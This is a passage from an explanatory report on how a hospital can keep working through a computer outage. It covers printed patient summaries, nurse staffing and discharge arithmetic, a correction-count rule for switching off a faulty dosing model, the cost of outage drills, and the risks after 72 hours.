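| Return of service | Wrong or missing records | Enter current drugs and allergies first; check AI output by hand for a day | Chief medical and nursing officers |

The hospital has 240 patients when the outage begins. A computer on each ward saves a four-page summary for every patient once an hour and can print without the network. Ten printers, each running at 20 pages a minute, can print all 960 pages in about five minutes. The summaries may be up to an hour out of date, so nurses have to ask about any drug given since the last copy.

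Staffing is a harder problem. The hospital normally has 48 nurses on a shift, one for every five patients. If working on paper takes 25% longer, it needs 60 nurses or has to cut the number of patients to 192. On an ordinary day, 60 patients go home, 36 arrive as emergencies and 24 come for planned treatment. If the hospital stops planned admissions, the number of patients falls by 24 a day and reaches 192 after two days. Until then, it needs about 30 extra nursing shifts in total.

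That calculation assumes patients can still go home at the usual rate. If missing paperwork cuts discharges by 40%, only 36 people leave each day, the same as the number of emergency admissions. The hospital stays at 240 patients and needs 72 extra nurse shifts over the three days. A supply of blank discharge forms and an agreement with local pharmacies and care homes might therefore save more staff time than anything else in the plan. The city's other hospitals will also be short of nurses, so the hospital should plan to call in its own off-duty and recently retired staff.

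The plan also needs a rule for a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Suppose a hospital's pharmacists handle about 400 orders a shift and normally correct the dosing model on two of them. The hospital could agree to switch the model off after seven corrections in one shift. If errors occur independently, this would cause a false alarm about three times a year. If the model's error rate rose to 3%, the hospital would switch it off in the first shift about 95% of the time. The rule works only if pharmacists check the doses, which they may do less carefully after years of good advice from the model.

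A hospital could have 600 clinical staff practice working through an outage for eight hours a year. At $60 an hour, that would cost $288,000 a year, or $2.88 million over ten years. The University of Vermont Medical Center's 28-day outage cost about $2.3 million a day. If an outage that expensive happened once in ten years, the drills would pay for themselves by avoiding a little over one day of losses. US hospitals that take Medicare patients already have to run two emergency exercises a year, and using one of them as an outage drill would reduce the extra cost.

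After 72 hours the plan becomes much less reliable. Staff get tired, medicines run low if suppliers have lost their ordering systems, and postponed operations become urgent. Patients who depend on the hospital from home, such as those with remote heart monitors, may be in danger sooner. The hospital should keep a printed list of these patients, with addresses as well as phone numbers, so someone can visit them on the first day.
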